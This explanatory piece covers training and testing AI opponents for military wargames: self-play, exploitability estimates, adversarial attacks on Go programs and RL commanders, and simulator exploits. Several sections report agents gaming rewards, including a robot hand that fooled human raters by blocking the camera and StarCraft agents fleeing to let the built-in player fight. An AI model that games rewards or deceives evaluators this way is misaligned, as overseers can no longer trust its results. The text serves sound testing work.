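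AlphaStar reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all of StarCraft II's three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In DeepMind's comparison of training methods, an agent trained by plain self-play earned a high rating but could no longer beat some of its earlier versions.

A main exploiter is about as close as published work comes to the unfair sparring partner that sponsors describe. It suits testing one fixed Blue plan, because the plan can stay the same while the exploiter searches for a weakness in it. It is a poor choice for a week of training games, because a captain who loses to its one tactic will change plan, and the exploiter may have no effective response. For those games, the sponsor wants a main agent that has already trained against exploiters.

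*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles, an algorithm that organises the same search more strictly. An oracle here is a procedure that returns a best response.

1. Start with one policy for Red and one for Blue, such as two existing scripts.
2. Play every Red policy against every Blue policy and put the win rates in a table.
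3. Work out the equilibrium mixture for each side from the table, as in the ridge game.
4. Train a new Red against Blue's mixture, drawing one Blue policy at random for each game. Train a new Blue against Red's mixture in the same way.
5. Add both newcomers to the table and return to step 2.
6. Stop when neither newcomer does noticeably better than the mixture its own side already has.

With the three tactics above, the algorithm might start with both sides rushing. The newcomers learn to ambush and win 80% of the time. In a table with only rush and ambush, the equilibrium is to ambush every time, so the next newcomers learn to screen and again win 80%. With all three tactics in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No newcomer can win more than half its games against that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

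In practice, this goes wrong at step 4, because reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. If training had failed to discover the screen, the algorithm would have stopped with a Red that always ambushes and returned that as an equilibrium. The step is also slow, since ten rounds need twenty training runs. If each run took as long as the one by Chance's team, a single machine doing them in turn would need 13 days in the simple simulation RET and more than 100 in Command, not counting the time to fill in the table.

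### Strong play without a population

Two recent results suggest that a well-controlled inner loop can do much of this work by itself. The Generals.io agent that Straka, Lisý and Schmid published in 2026 trained without human games to imitate, a pool of past opponents, or any reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of self-play on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial on the public server. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Against the 2025 agent, which had needed human games, additional rewards and past opponents, it won 22 games and lost one, when its connection failed.

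An untrained agent rarely finds the enemy's base by chance in a full-sized game, so Straka and colleagues first placed the bases two to six squares apart and widened the gap in five stages. A wargame designer could do the same by starting Red's tanks close to the trucks. The team also entered a running average of the network's parameters in the trial, instead of the latest version. Once training was well under way, the average was rated 65 points above the latest version, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games between them. They attribute this to the average retaining skill against opponents that the latest version no longer faces. If so, averaging gives a little of the protection of a pool with almost no extra computation.

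The other result is in Stratego, a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program whose training controls the circling directly by pulling the policy towards random play and limiting how far each update can move it. Early on, the updates are large and the pull is strong, which helps to stop the policy from jumping from all rush to all ambush. As the policy improves, the designers weaken the pull and make the updates smaller. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

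Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network guesses the enemy's hidden pieces, and the program plays out possible moves under many such guesses and adjusts its choice based on the results. A good Red commander does the same with incomplete intelligence. The guesses are based on an enemy who plays as Ataraxos would, although the team trained the guessing network in a way meant to help it cope with unfamiliar opponents.

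Ataraxos played twenty games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won fifteen, drew four and lost one. The match was a harder test than most because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time between games to look for weaknesses, and received $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee. Training cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier industrial project used about 500 times as much computation for reinforcement learning without reaching the level of the best players.

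In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), which the Generals.io experiment builds on, Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability in small test games and found that carefully tuned ordinary methods did as well as specialised ones. A sponsor with a limited budget should probably begin with self-play of this kind instead of paying for a population, and spend the savings on exploiters at the end.

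The main obstacle is simulator speed. Ataraxos trained for 208 billion steps in a simulator written for the purpose. At the 85 steps a second that Chance's team got from Command, as many steps would take about 78 years. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems with "fast, accurate simulators", and few wargames have such a simulator.

### How a strong agent can hide a weakness

Straka and Schmid's 2025 results show that two agents can have the same win rate against one opponent and still differ in strength. Their agent trained with the added reward and their final agent, trained against the pool, each beat the imitation agent in 73.6% of games. When the two played each other, the final agent won 70.2% of the time. Straka and Schmid found this difference only because they tested every pair of agents.

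Testing Red against more opponents of the same kind adds little. A Red can beat fifty Blues that all cross in the north and still have no defence in the south. Its average score against the fifty depends on how many of them were built to exploit a given weakness, whereas an opponent who has found that weakness will exploit it every time.

The clearest case is in Go, where the free program KataGo plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it trained first against weakened versions so that it would sometimes win. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and its training took far less computing than KataGo's had.

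Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the same trick without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. Self-play had never taught KataGo to deal with such rings, presumably because no sensible opponent would have let one affect the game.

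Defending against the attack has proved difficult. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One, already used by KataGo's developers, was to add positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The other two were to alternate rounds of attack and retraining, and to replace the usual type of network with a different one. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three in most games, usually with another version of the ring. A developer who reports that Red now defeats every known attack has therefore not shown that it can resist new ones. The last step before delivery should be a new attack on the final version, with no retraining afterwards.

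Go's exact rules and lack of hidden information favor a defender, so there is little reason to expect a Red trained in a combat simulation to be harder to exploit than a Go program. Ataraxos's match is encouraging, but Niemeijer had only twenty games to find a weakness, while a trained adversary can play millions.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained Blue commanders in two StarCraft II scenarios, an attack across a dry riverbed with two crossing points and the defence of a desert base. They then attacked each commander by slightly altering the map image and unit data it received, using the commander's own network to calculate which changes would mislead it most.

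In most cases, even small changes cut the reward sharply. Some units moved back and forth around one spot, and others set off for parts of the map that held no enemy. In the riverbed scenario, the aircraft that Blue needed in order to win finished with an average of 2% of their health. But the tampering hardly affected a commander that already played the riverbed scenario badly, or a half-trained version of a better commander. Dabholkar and colleagues found that these weaker agents tended to choose the same action whatever small changes they saw, so resistance to tampering is worth reporting only alongside the agent's ordinary playing strength.

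This attack requires access to Red's network and its data feed, and a captain at a wargame has neither. It matters more for systems that plan from live sensor data. The Go result is a more relevant warning for an ordinary Red, because that attacker only needed to make legal moves.

### Estimating exploitability with a fresh opponent

Nobody can calculate the exact best response to Red in a realistic simulation, so testers use the Go researchers' method instead. They freeze the finished Red, train a new Blue solely to beat it, and count how often that Blue wins. The new Blue should have the same sensors and delays as a real player, or it will find weaknesses that no real player could use.

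Suppose the finished Red wins 90% of its games against the Blues it trained with, and the best new Blue beats it in 65%. Turning this into exploitability requires the equilibrium win rate. In a game with equal sides it is 50%, so Red, which now wins only 35%, has an exploitability of at least 15 points. Most wargames are unequal and their equilibrium is unknown. The testers can get round this by attacking both sides. Let *v* be Red's unknown win rate at equilibrium, *b* the new Blue's win rate against the finished Red, and *r* a new Red's win rate against the finished Blue. Then

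Red's exploitability = v − (1 − b)

Blue's exploitability = r − v

and the two together come to r + b − 1, in which *v* has disappeared. If *b* is 0.65 and *r* is 0.60, the pair has a combined exploitability of 0.25. The sum doesn't show how much of that belongs to Red, but it should fall as training improves both sides.

All these figures are minimums, because a better attacker might have won more often. If an attacker wins no games, Red may be sound, or the attacker may never have learned to play. Testers can check by planting a weakness in a copy of Red, for example by making it never guard the south bridge in the last four turns, and then training an attacker against the copy by the same method. If that attacker doesn't find the planted weakness, the earlier failure against the real Red is little evidence that Red is sound.

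Training several attackers from different starting points also helps, including one from scratch, one from a copy of the Blue that Red trained with, and one that first faces weakened versions of Red. The testers should then play the best attacker in a fresh set of games, because the highest of several scores tends to overstate an attacker's strength. If five attackers each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games each, the best score will average about 56% by luck alone.

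Finally, the testers should record how many games the attacker needed to find a weakness and watch how it wins. A captain is unlikely to find in an afternoon a weakness that took the attacker twenty million games. But if the winning method is simple, as it was in Go, one player can quickly explain it to the others, and Blue will then practise that method instead of the battle.

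## Telling transferable tactics from simulator exploits

A Red that beats every new Blue may still be winning through a fault in the simulation. Strength tests won't reveal the fault, because the Blues in those tests fight in the same software. For example, the drones parked on our two bridges would stop any number of well-trained trucks. The sponsor wants transferable tactics, meaning tactics that would still work outside the simulation. To recognise them, somebody has to check how the simulation differs from the real world.

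### Why training finds faults

The learning calculation doesn't represent what a drone or a bridge is, only that trucks stop when a drone occupies a certain square and that reward follows. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of learning programs that surprised their developers. They point out that designers leave many constraints unwritten because human players respect them out of common sense, but only the code constrains an agent.

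An agent is also more likely than a human player to find faults in the simulator because it plays far more games. Suppose a player moving at random would find a certain fault once in 100,000 games. At that rate, an officer who plays two games a week would take almost a thousand years to find it. An agent that plays a million games would find it about ten times, and each time the reward would make the moves that led to it a little more likely.

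The ridge game shows what happens next. Suppose an error in the terrain data lets Red's tanks drive through a cliff and come out behind Blue's headquarters. Red's chances of winning are now:

| | Blue defends forward | Blue keeps a mobile reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks frontally | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Red attacks the flank | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Red drives through the cliff | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The cliff route is better for Red than either real attack, whatever Blue does, so Red soon plays nothing else. Blue then wins one game in ten with either defence, so training no longer favours one over the other, and a captain who plays against this Red learns nothing about holding a ridge. Red's win rate at equilibrium has risen from 50% to 90%, so a chart of win rates would show the exploit as a large improvement.

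A smaller fault can do nearly as much damage. Say the cliff route wins only 0.55 against both defences. If Blue defends forward with probability *q*, the real attacks do no better than that when

0.6 − 0.3q ≤ 0.55, so q is at least 1/6

0.4 + 0.3q ≤ 0.55, so q is at most 1/2

Blue can easily stay between those limits, but at equilibrium Red still drives through the cliff every time. In this game, Red will abandon both real attacks for any fault that lets it win more than half the time against each defence. A 55% win rate would probably not make anyone suspicious.

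The danger is greater when the simulation is itself a learned model. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that predicted how the game would develop. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs disappear as they formed. This policy would fail in the real game. The network's predictions were worst in situations missing from its training data, and the agent reached those situations by searching for reward. BAE's simplified model in SCEPTER could fail in the same way, so the later check in a detailed simulation is essential.

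### EURISKO's fleets

The classic wargame case predates modern reinforcement learning. In 1981 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University entered a national tournament of Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron with a fleet designed mostly by a program called EURISKO. Each player in the game spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, each ship had about 50 settings, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships.

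EURISKO altered fleets, fought them against one another in simulation and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Although this method differs from reinforcement learning, it also keeps whatever wins under the game's rules. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the program fought some 10,000 battles. Lenat read the results each morning and removed the rules he thought were mistaken. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

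Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. Several opponents resigned early, and Lenat won the tournament without having played the game before.

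In *Nature of Heuristics III*, Lenat concluded that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules, with little application to real naval design. Its designs are therefore poor evidence that a navy should buy many cheap ships instead of a few expensive ones. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit left 100.

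Other loopholes concerned damage. Most of the ships carried a single laser to absorb hits. The fleet also had one tiny ship that no normal enemy could hit. If EURISKO was losing, that ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle would start again. Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, who surrendered without fighting.

The most unrealistic part of EURISKO's fleet may have been its missiles rather than its oddest ships. After the 1981 season, Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, called missiles the greatest problem in the game because they weighed nothing and the launchers never ran out. Missiles were EURISKO's main armament, so its whole approach may have depended on rules that left out logistics. Housman proposed limited magazines, a small chance of hitting any ship, and an end to repairs during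 tournament battles.

The organisers banned repairs and changed other rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat found that the new rules had removed most of the old loopholes and opened others. The organisers told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again in 1983, so he withdrew. A sponsor who fixes loopholes in a simulation should likewise expect new ones, and budget for more than one round of fixes.

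### Learned agents at the edge of the map

A more recent case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a research test in which a separate learned agent controls each unit in a small StarCraft II battle. Jakob Foerster, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that in early experiments the rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. When the team watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. The developers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in player could not step in.

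In a hybrid Red, a learned commander gives orders to scripted units. If the scripts fight better when left alone, training may produce a commander that gives no useful orders, and the sponsor would have paid for a learned opponent that is effectively scripted. Replaying the same games without the commander would show whether it contributes anything.

The same test also had a faulty reward. One of StarCraft's armies has shields that recover over time, and the developers rewarded agents for damaging them. Instead of finishing off these enemies, the agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. The simulation was working as intended, so the repair belonged in the reward, as it did with the bonus for entering a town. It helps to establish whether the simulation or the reward is at fault before changing either.

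Training produced both sensible tactics and simulator exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders got a head start, and neither team received a reward for touching the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were using the objects to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the walls.

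The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. Dharna and colleagues explain that the software let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the outer wall, and the seekers could then no longer use it. In an earlier version with no outer wall, the hiders had picked up a piece of wall to hide behind and run away forever.

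The seekers learned to climb walls with a ramp, which would work in a real yard, and to surf on a box, which is impossible outside the software. Both tactics appeared during the same training, for the same reward, and the hiders had to respond to both. The ramp tactic supports Black and Darken's hope that agents can find ideas that people miss, but somebody still had to watch the games to distinguish it from the simulator exploit.

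Military projects seem to publish few cases of simulator exploits, though some take precautions against them. In their coastal scenario, Chance and colleagues took ten points from any Red unit that strayed too far from the battle area. They also gave no reward for a step in which a unit tried to enter terrain it couldn't cross, as when a ship tried to sail onto land.

### Noticing a suspicious win and replaying it

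Developers first have to decide which games to examine. A sudden jump in Red's win rate may indicate an exploit, because a new exploit often wins much more often than the tactics it replaces. A good new tactic can also cause a jump, so developers should save copies of Red regularly and compare games from just before the jump with games from just after it.

Units gathering at the edge of the map, or doing all their fighting in the last two turns, can also be signs of an exploit. So can Red winning without firing, or battles running far too long. In Traveller, Housman reported some battles that ran for more than 400 turns without a result.

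In the ridge table, Red's real attacks do 0.3 better or worse depending on Blue's defence, while the cliff route does equally well against both defences. Testers can therefore also look for exploits by playing Red against several very different Blues, including some deliberately bad ones. If Red's win rate hardly changes, either Red has an overwhelming advantage or Blue's decisions have stopped mattering, and both possibilities need an explanation.

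Software can help choose which games people watch. In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor (2026) trained models to predict the winner of simulated air battles between two pairs of aircraft. They wanted to find tactical errors and new game plans among the agents of DARPA's AIR programme, which develops AI for air combat. Their best model was right 91.7% of the time. At that accuracy, about 83 games in every 1,000 would end differently from the prediction, and people could watch those first. But a predictor trained on games full of exploits won't flag those exploits as unusual, so it should be trained on games played before the jump.

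Developers and officers should then watch the replays together. An officer can see that a truck would fit under a drone, but may need a developer to look up the rule that stopped it. The developer may not know that real trucks behave differently. For each important event, the replay should show the rule that settled the result and the numbers it used.

Chance and colleagues built a playback tool and maps of where units spent their time. They saw Red's aircraft wait at the maximum range of Blue's air defences until all the aircraft assigned to suppress those defences could attack together. An officer would probably recognise this as sensible massing of force. A developer might add that waiting there is safe only if the missiles' range ends at an exact distance, which may be true in the simulator but isn't in real combat. A useful next test would be whether the tactic still works when the range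 is less exact.

Officers who call a strange tactic an exploit should be able to say what would stop it in reality, because strangeness alone is weak evidence. Experienced Traveller players jeered at EURISKO's fleets in both years. The players were right that the fleets were unrealistic, but the fleets won. When the program AlphaGo played an unconventional move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was sound, and because the rules of Go are exact, there was no simulation fault to exploit. Human players have since adopted some of the program's ideas.

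The reviewers' approval should not become part of Red's reward without other checks. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from people who watched video clips and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. A Red rewarded for plausible-looking replays could similarly learn to make its replays look plausible without using plausible tactics.

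### Changing the simulation's numbers

If the replay does not settle the matter, the next step is to find out which numbers the tactic depends on. Suppose Blue has an air-defence battery whose missiles reach 39 km, and Red attacks it with missile launchers guided by their own radar. Red has learned two tactics. In the standoff attack, the launchers fire as soon as their radar finds the battery. In the decoy attack, cheap drones draw Blue's fire before the launchers move in. The simulation gives Red's radar a range of 40 km, but intelligence officers think the real figure could be anywhere from 37 to 42. The testers set it to 38 km and play 1,000 games with each tactic at each setting, without retraining Red:

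| Tactic | Red wins with radar at 40 km | Red wins with radar at 38 km |
|---|---|---|
| Standoff attack | 90% | 35% |
| Decoy attack | 72% | 68% |

The standard error of each difference is about 2 points. The standoff attack's loss of 55 points is therefore far too large to be luck, but the decoy attack's loss of 4 points is only about two standard errors and might be mostly luck.

At 40 km the standoff attack looks much better, but a real commander would not know the true range. If *w* is the probability that it is 40 km and the only alternative is 38, the expected win rates are

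standoff attack: 35 + 55w

decoy attack: 68 + 4w

These are equal when *w* is about 0.65. A commander who is less than about 65% sure of the longer range should choose the decoy attack, but a sponsor who saw only the results at 40 km would choose the other attack.

None of this proves that the standoff attack is a simulator exploit. With a range of 40 km, Red's radar sees 1 km farther than Blue's missiles can reach, so the launchers can fire from safety, but with a range of 38 km, they have to come within Blue's reach before they can see anything. Real battles have thresholds like this, and a small change in range can decide who shoots first. But the same figures could come from a programming error that hides any launcher exactly 40 km away.

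One more test can separate the two explanations. The testers leave Red's radar at 38 km and cut the reach of Blue's missiles from 39 km to 37, so Red again outranges Blue by 1 km. Red's win rate should return to about 90% if that advantage was the cause, and stay low if the tactic depended on an error at exactly 40 km. If it does return, the sponsor has learned that the ranges of that radar and missile matter a great deal, so intelligence officers have specific figures to look for.

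The testers should also retrain Red at 38 km, since a frozen Red may fail only because it has learned to stop at the wrong distance. If the retrained Red wins 85% of its games with another version of the same attack, the tactic is more robust than the particular policy. If it abandons the attack, the tactic probably depended on the longer range.

The decoy attack may still be an exploit even though it passed. It may work because Blue's simulated crews fire at every drone, which real crews might not do, and changing the radar's range would not test for that. Likewise, no reasonable change to the damage done by Traveller's missiles would have revealed that the missiles weighed nothing. Testers have to vary the assumptions the tactic depends on, including rules as well as numbers.

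The ranges should reflect real uncertainty. A change of 2 km is a fair test for an enemy radar that nobody has measured, but pointless for a Blue radar that engineers have measured to within 100 metres. Somebody other than the developer should choose the changes, much as the government supplied its own in Gamebreaker. Software can also search for combinations of changes that defeat an agent. *Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a Naval Postgraduate School dissertation, combines sensitivity analysis with search methods to do this.

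Designers can reduce exploits by varying the simulator's parameters during training. If the radar's range is different in every game, Red cannot build a tactic around a range of exactly 40 km. It can still exploit any fault present at every setting.

### A second simulation and the real cost

Developers should next test a tactic that survives these changes in a simulation with a different model of combat, preferably one built by a different team. One way is to transfer the policy, which requires both programs to accept the same orders and give the same reports. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) describes a Norwegian defence research system with a simple air-combat simulation that its developers designed to be interchangeable with others.

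Alternatively, an officer can write the tactic down as a plan and play it by hand in the second simulation. This is slower but also tests whether people have understood the tactic. If the written plan loses in the original simulation, where the policy wins, the policy is relying on something the officer missed.

If a tactic works in one simulation but not the other, the developers still have to find the rule that causes the difference to learn which simulation is wrong. Success in both is encouraging, but less so if the simulations share data or rules. Both might take their missile data from the same handbook, for example, and the drone trick would work in any simulation that allows only one unit per square.

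The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin went further in 2025 with Have Remy, a project to train AI agents to dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved up to more detailed simulations, and at least five of them flew a modified F-16 with a crew on board. They mostly flew as expected, but sometimes made moves the pilots did not recognise. Once, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, so the crew floated out of their seats.

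That manoeuvre might have looked like an error in a replay, but a real aircraft could fly it. Have Remy is good evidence that the agents' flying transferred to a real aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the same flying would defeat a real missile, because the missiles were simulated even during the flights.

A program can exploit peculiarities of even a fully physical test. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. The program instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. A tactic that works on one training range may also depend on something about that range, so testing an important result at a second location is worth the expense.

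The sponsor must also work out what the tactic would require, because many simulations leave out fuel, training and command. Suppose Red's aircraft circle for 35 minutes outside Blue's air defences, each burning 50 kg of fuel a minute. Each needs 1,750 kg for this but has only 1,000 kg to spare, so the attack is impossible as played. It may become possible if the aircraft take off later or refuel in the air. The testers should add those options to the simulation and see whether Red still wins.

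Counting the orders a tactic requires can show whether a commander could give them in time. If twelve units must act within the same minute, and one officer needs ten seconds to give each order by radio, the orders take two minutes. A simpler signal arranged beforehand might solve this, but the crews would have to practise it. Officers have to judge the training needed and the acceptable risk, as with the head-on gun attacks in DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest. A tactic that fails on command, training or risk may not be a simulator exploit in the narrow sense, but it isn't transferable until somebody finds a way to meet those requirements.

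### Repairing the fault or reporting it

Correcting the simulation is usually better than penalizing Red for using the fault. In the ridge game with the cliff, suppose Red gets 1 point for a win and loses points each time it drives through the rock. The cliff route earns 0.9 before the penalty, and the real attacks earn 0.5 at equilibrium, so Red will keep driving through the cliff if the penalty is below 0.4. A much larger penalty works, but if the software applies it too broadly, Red may also avoid the legitimate road beside the cliff. Correcting the terrain data so that vehicles can't pass through the rock avoids both problems.

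Some faults need a penalty or a ban, for example when the developers cannot change a commercial simulation. A limit on the area of battle is also reasonable if nobody has modelled the land beyond it. The sponsor should then know that Red could not try a wide detour.

After the repair, Red and Blue both need retraining. Blue may have spent millions of games in which its choice of defence did not matter, and Red may have lost the ability to attack without the exploit. Restarting from copies saved before the exploit appeared can save time. The testers should then repeat the whole procedure, since the repair may have opened another loophole. Repeating it can be fairly quick if the developers can reproduce the behaviour at will. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes recreating in simulation what the company's agents had done in flight, then developing and testing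 corrections within hours.

If there is no time to fix the simulator, an umpire can forbid the exploit during the game. The results should then include the fault, the number of games it affected and Red's win rate excluding those games. That win rate is only a rough guide, because Red might have won some of the excluded games without the exploit.

### When the fault itself is useful

When Blue's own plans rest on the same simulation, discarding the exploits Red finds wastes the best part of the result. Suppose Blue's staff used the simulation to decide that three air-defence batteries can protect a port. Red then beats all three by sending 21 drones, because the software lets each battery's radar track only 20 targets and all three radars track the same 20.

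The limit may be an old programming shortcut. If so, Red's victory is not evidence about a real attack on the port, but the staff should still correct the software and rerun their own study. If the study now recommends two or five batteries instead of three, Red's victory has helped them avoid an expensive mistake. If it still recommends three, the fault did not affect the plan.

The radar's limit may also be real. The programmers might have copied it from the radar's specifications without the officers reviewing the replay knowing about it. In that case, the supposed exploit is a weakness that a real enemy could use. Only someone who knows the actual radar can tell, so the testers should ask an engineer before changing the simulator. Millennium Challenge 2002 had a related ambiguity. The exercise's safety rules put the fleet unusually close to shore, which could have been mistaken for a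 weakness in naval planning.

A simulation's publisher has its own reason to welcome the discovery of exploits, since an agent can test the software inexpensively by playing a million games.

It makes sense to let Red search for simulator faults before the wargame, and to report them to the developers and to anyone whose plans depend on the software. The faults should still be removed from the version that officers play, because an officer who spends an afternoon losing to tanks that drive through a cliff is testing the terrain data instead of learning to defend a ridge.

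## Judging whether the opponent resembles a real adversary

Even without simulator exploits, Red can win every game with tactics that would work on a real battlefield and still fight unlike any enemy Blue will meet. If the captain at the bridges faces an army that always halts at dusk to wait for orders, a Red that attacks through the night is a harder opponent but a less accurate model of that army. Win rates and exploitability measure only strength, so a sponsor who has asked what a named enemy will probably do needs other tests.

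### What Red and the enemy could have in common

A faithful Red could share the enemy's doctrine, its aims, its mistakes or the limits on its commanders. The evidence for each is different:

| What Red shares with the enemy | What a faithful Red might do at the bridges | Evidence available to designers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Keep one platoon in reserve, as its manual requires | Manuals, observed exercises |
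| Aims and tolerance of risk | Withdraw after losing half its tanks | Past crises and campaigns, intelligence assessments |
| Errors | Send both platoons after a false report | Battle histories, prisoners' accounts |
| Limits of command | Wait for permission before changing bridges | Known headquarters and radios, reaction times in exercises |

Doctrine is usually the best-documented aspect of how an adversary fights. For COMBAT, DARPA could name a published study of Russian tactics as the starting point. Limits of command are also fairly easy to represent, since analysts can time an army's reactions in exercises and designers can delay Red's orders to match.

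An adversary's aims are harder to judge, because the evidence is a handful of past crises with different stakes. Designers can at least avoid relying on one guess. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a separate reward for each concern, such as saving fuel or staying undetected, and learns to balance them. A sponsor could use this method to train a cautious Red and a reckless one, then check whether Blue's plan works against both.

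The real enemy's mistakes are the hardest part of its behaviour to preserve in Red. Training removes any habit that lowers Red's reward, so Red stops making those mistakes and Blue never practises exploiting them. Rewarding Red for blundering would be perverse, but designers can build the causes of the mistakes into the simulation. For example, they can have Red's subordinates exaggerate their successes, so that Red is as badly informed as the real commander.

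Recordings of people could supply several of these features. Gorton and colleagues say fighter pilots now train against simulated aircraft so predictable that instructors have to control many of their actions by hand. Agents could learn more natural behaviour from recorded flights, but earlier work they cite found such data scarce, noisy and incomplete. A Western air force will also have far more recordings of its own pilots than of anyone else's. The survey lists four requirements for realistic behaviour, one of which is the ability to instruct. Real enemies don't try to instruct, so a contract that requires "realism" may be requiring both an opponent that behaves like the enemy and one that teaches.

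### What validation rules require

DoD Instruction 5000.61 sets out the Pentagon's rules for validating models. Verification means checking that the software does what its designers specified. Validation means finding out how accurately the model and its data represent the real world for the intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose. A Red can therefore be valid only for a particular use. An office could accredit one for testing whether an enemy can surprise a convoy at a crossing, and reject the same Red for estimating how many trucks would be lost in a war.

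Validation rules work well for models of a missile's flight path, because engineers can fire missiles and compare the results with the model. Nobody can test a model of a foreign general by putting the general through the same decision repeatedly. For models of people, sponsors have mostly relied on face validation, in which experts watch the model and judge whether its behaviour looks right. The US National Research Council's 2008 report *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation* argued that validation methods developed for physical systems do not suit models of human behaviour, and that these models should be judged by whether they are useful for their purpose.

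Judging an opponent by its usefulness is risky because a sponsor may find a weak, familiar enemy very useful. A safer approach is to write down, before training, which decision the game will inform and which features of the enemy could change that decision. For example, if the question is whether two escorts are enough, whether Red keeps a reserve matters far more than whether its messages sound Russian.

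### Measuring resemblance

In a blind test, experts watch replays and judge whether a person or the agent is playing Red. Experts who can't tell the difference will be right about half the time. With 100 independent judgements, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a score of 56% is consistent with guessing but also with a modest ability to spot the agent.

*The training force of the future* (2026), from the Australian Department of Defence, reports that participants in a simulator for air battle managers could not tell AI agents from human role players. The department gave no figures. Its scientists had also modelled the agents on experienced operators, so the experiment shows that software can pass for a competent colleague, but not that it can pass for an adversary. Blind tests of Red have a similar weakness. The human replays usually show Blue's own officers pretending to be the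 enemy, so an agent that passes has matched their imitation.

Testers can also compare how often the agent and human Red commanders choose each action, but the overall rates can match even when the two respond differently to Blue. Suppose that in exercise records, commanders attacked the flank in 30% of games, and the agent does too. The commanders attacked it in 55% of games when Blue had left it open and 5% when Blue guarded it, but the agent attacks in 30% either way. Testers should therefore compare rates within similar situations, or check what probability the agent gave to each move that a commander made.

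Judging whether the opponent resembles a real adversary takes more data than most armies have. For example, a rate of 55% measured over 25 games has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Exercise records are also biased, because organisers may choose Red's attacks to give Blue practice.

The third measure is agreement with intelligence assessments. Before seeing Red play, analysts estimate how likely the enemy would be to choose each option in, say, twenty situations, and testers compare these estimates with Red's choices. If the designers built Red from the same analysts' reports, agreement shows only that they followed the reports. Using a separate group of analysts is better, although both groups may rely on the same sources.

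The most serious weakness of all these measures is that there is no record of a future war to check Red against. Past campaigns involved different weapons and commanders, and nobody dies in an exercise. Testers can partly get around this by giving designers only the evidence available before an earlier war, then comparing the resulting Red with what the army did. But this tests Red against only one war, and designers who know how that war went may unintentionally build that knowledge into Red. Many analysts who knew Russian doctrine well expected a different campaign from the one Russia began in February 2022, so a Red built from the same manuals might also have been wrong.

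### Training Red to stay close to doctrine

Designers can also encourage resemblance during training. They first need a reference policy, written τ, which gives the probability that a human or doctrinal commander would choose each action. Red then learns the policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ × divergence of π from τ

The divergence is the sum, over all actions, of π(a) × ln[π(a)/τ(a)]. It is zero when Red plays exactly like the reference and grows as Red moves away from it. The number λ sets the price of moving away. For a single decision in which action *a* has value Q(a), the best policy makes the probability of each action proportional to

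τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

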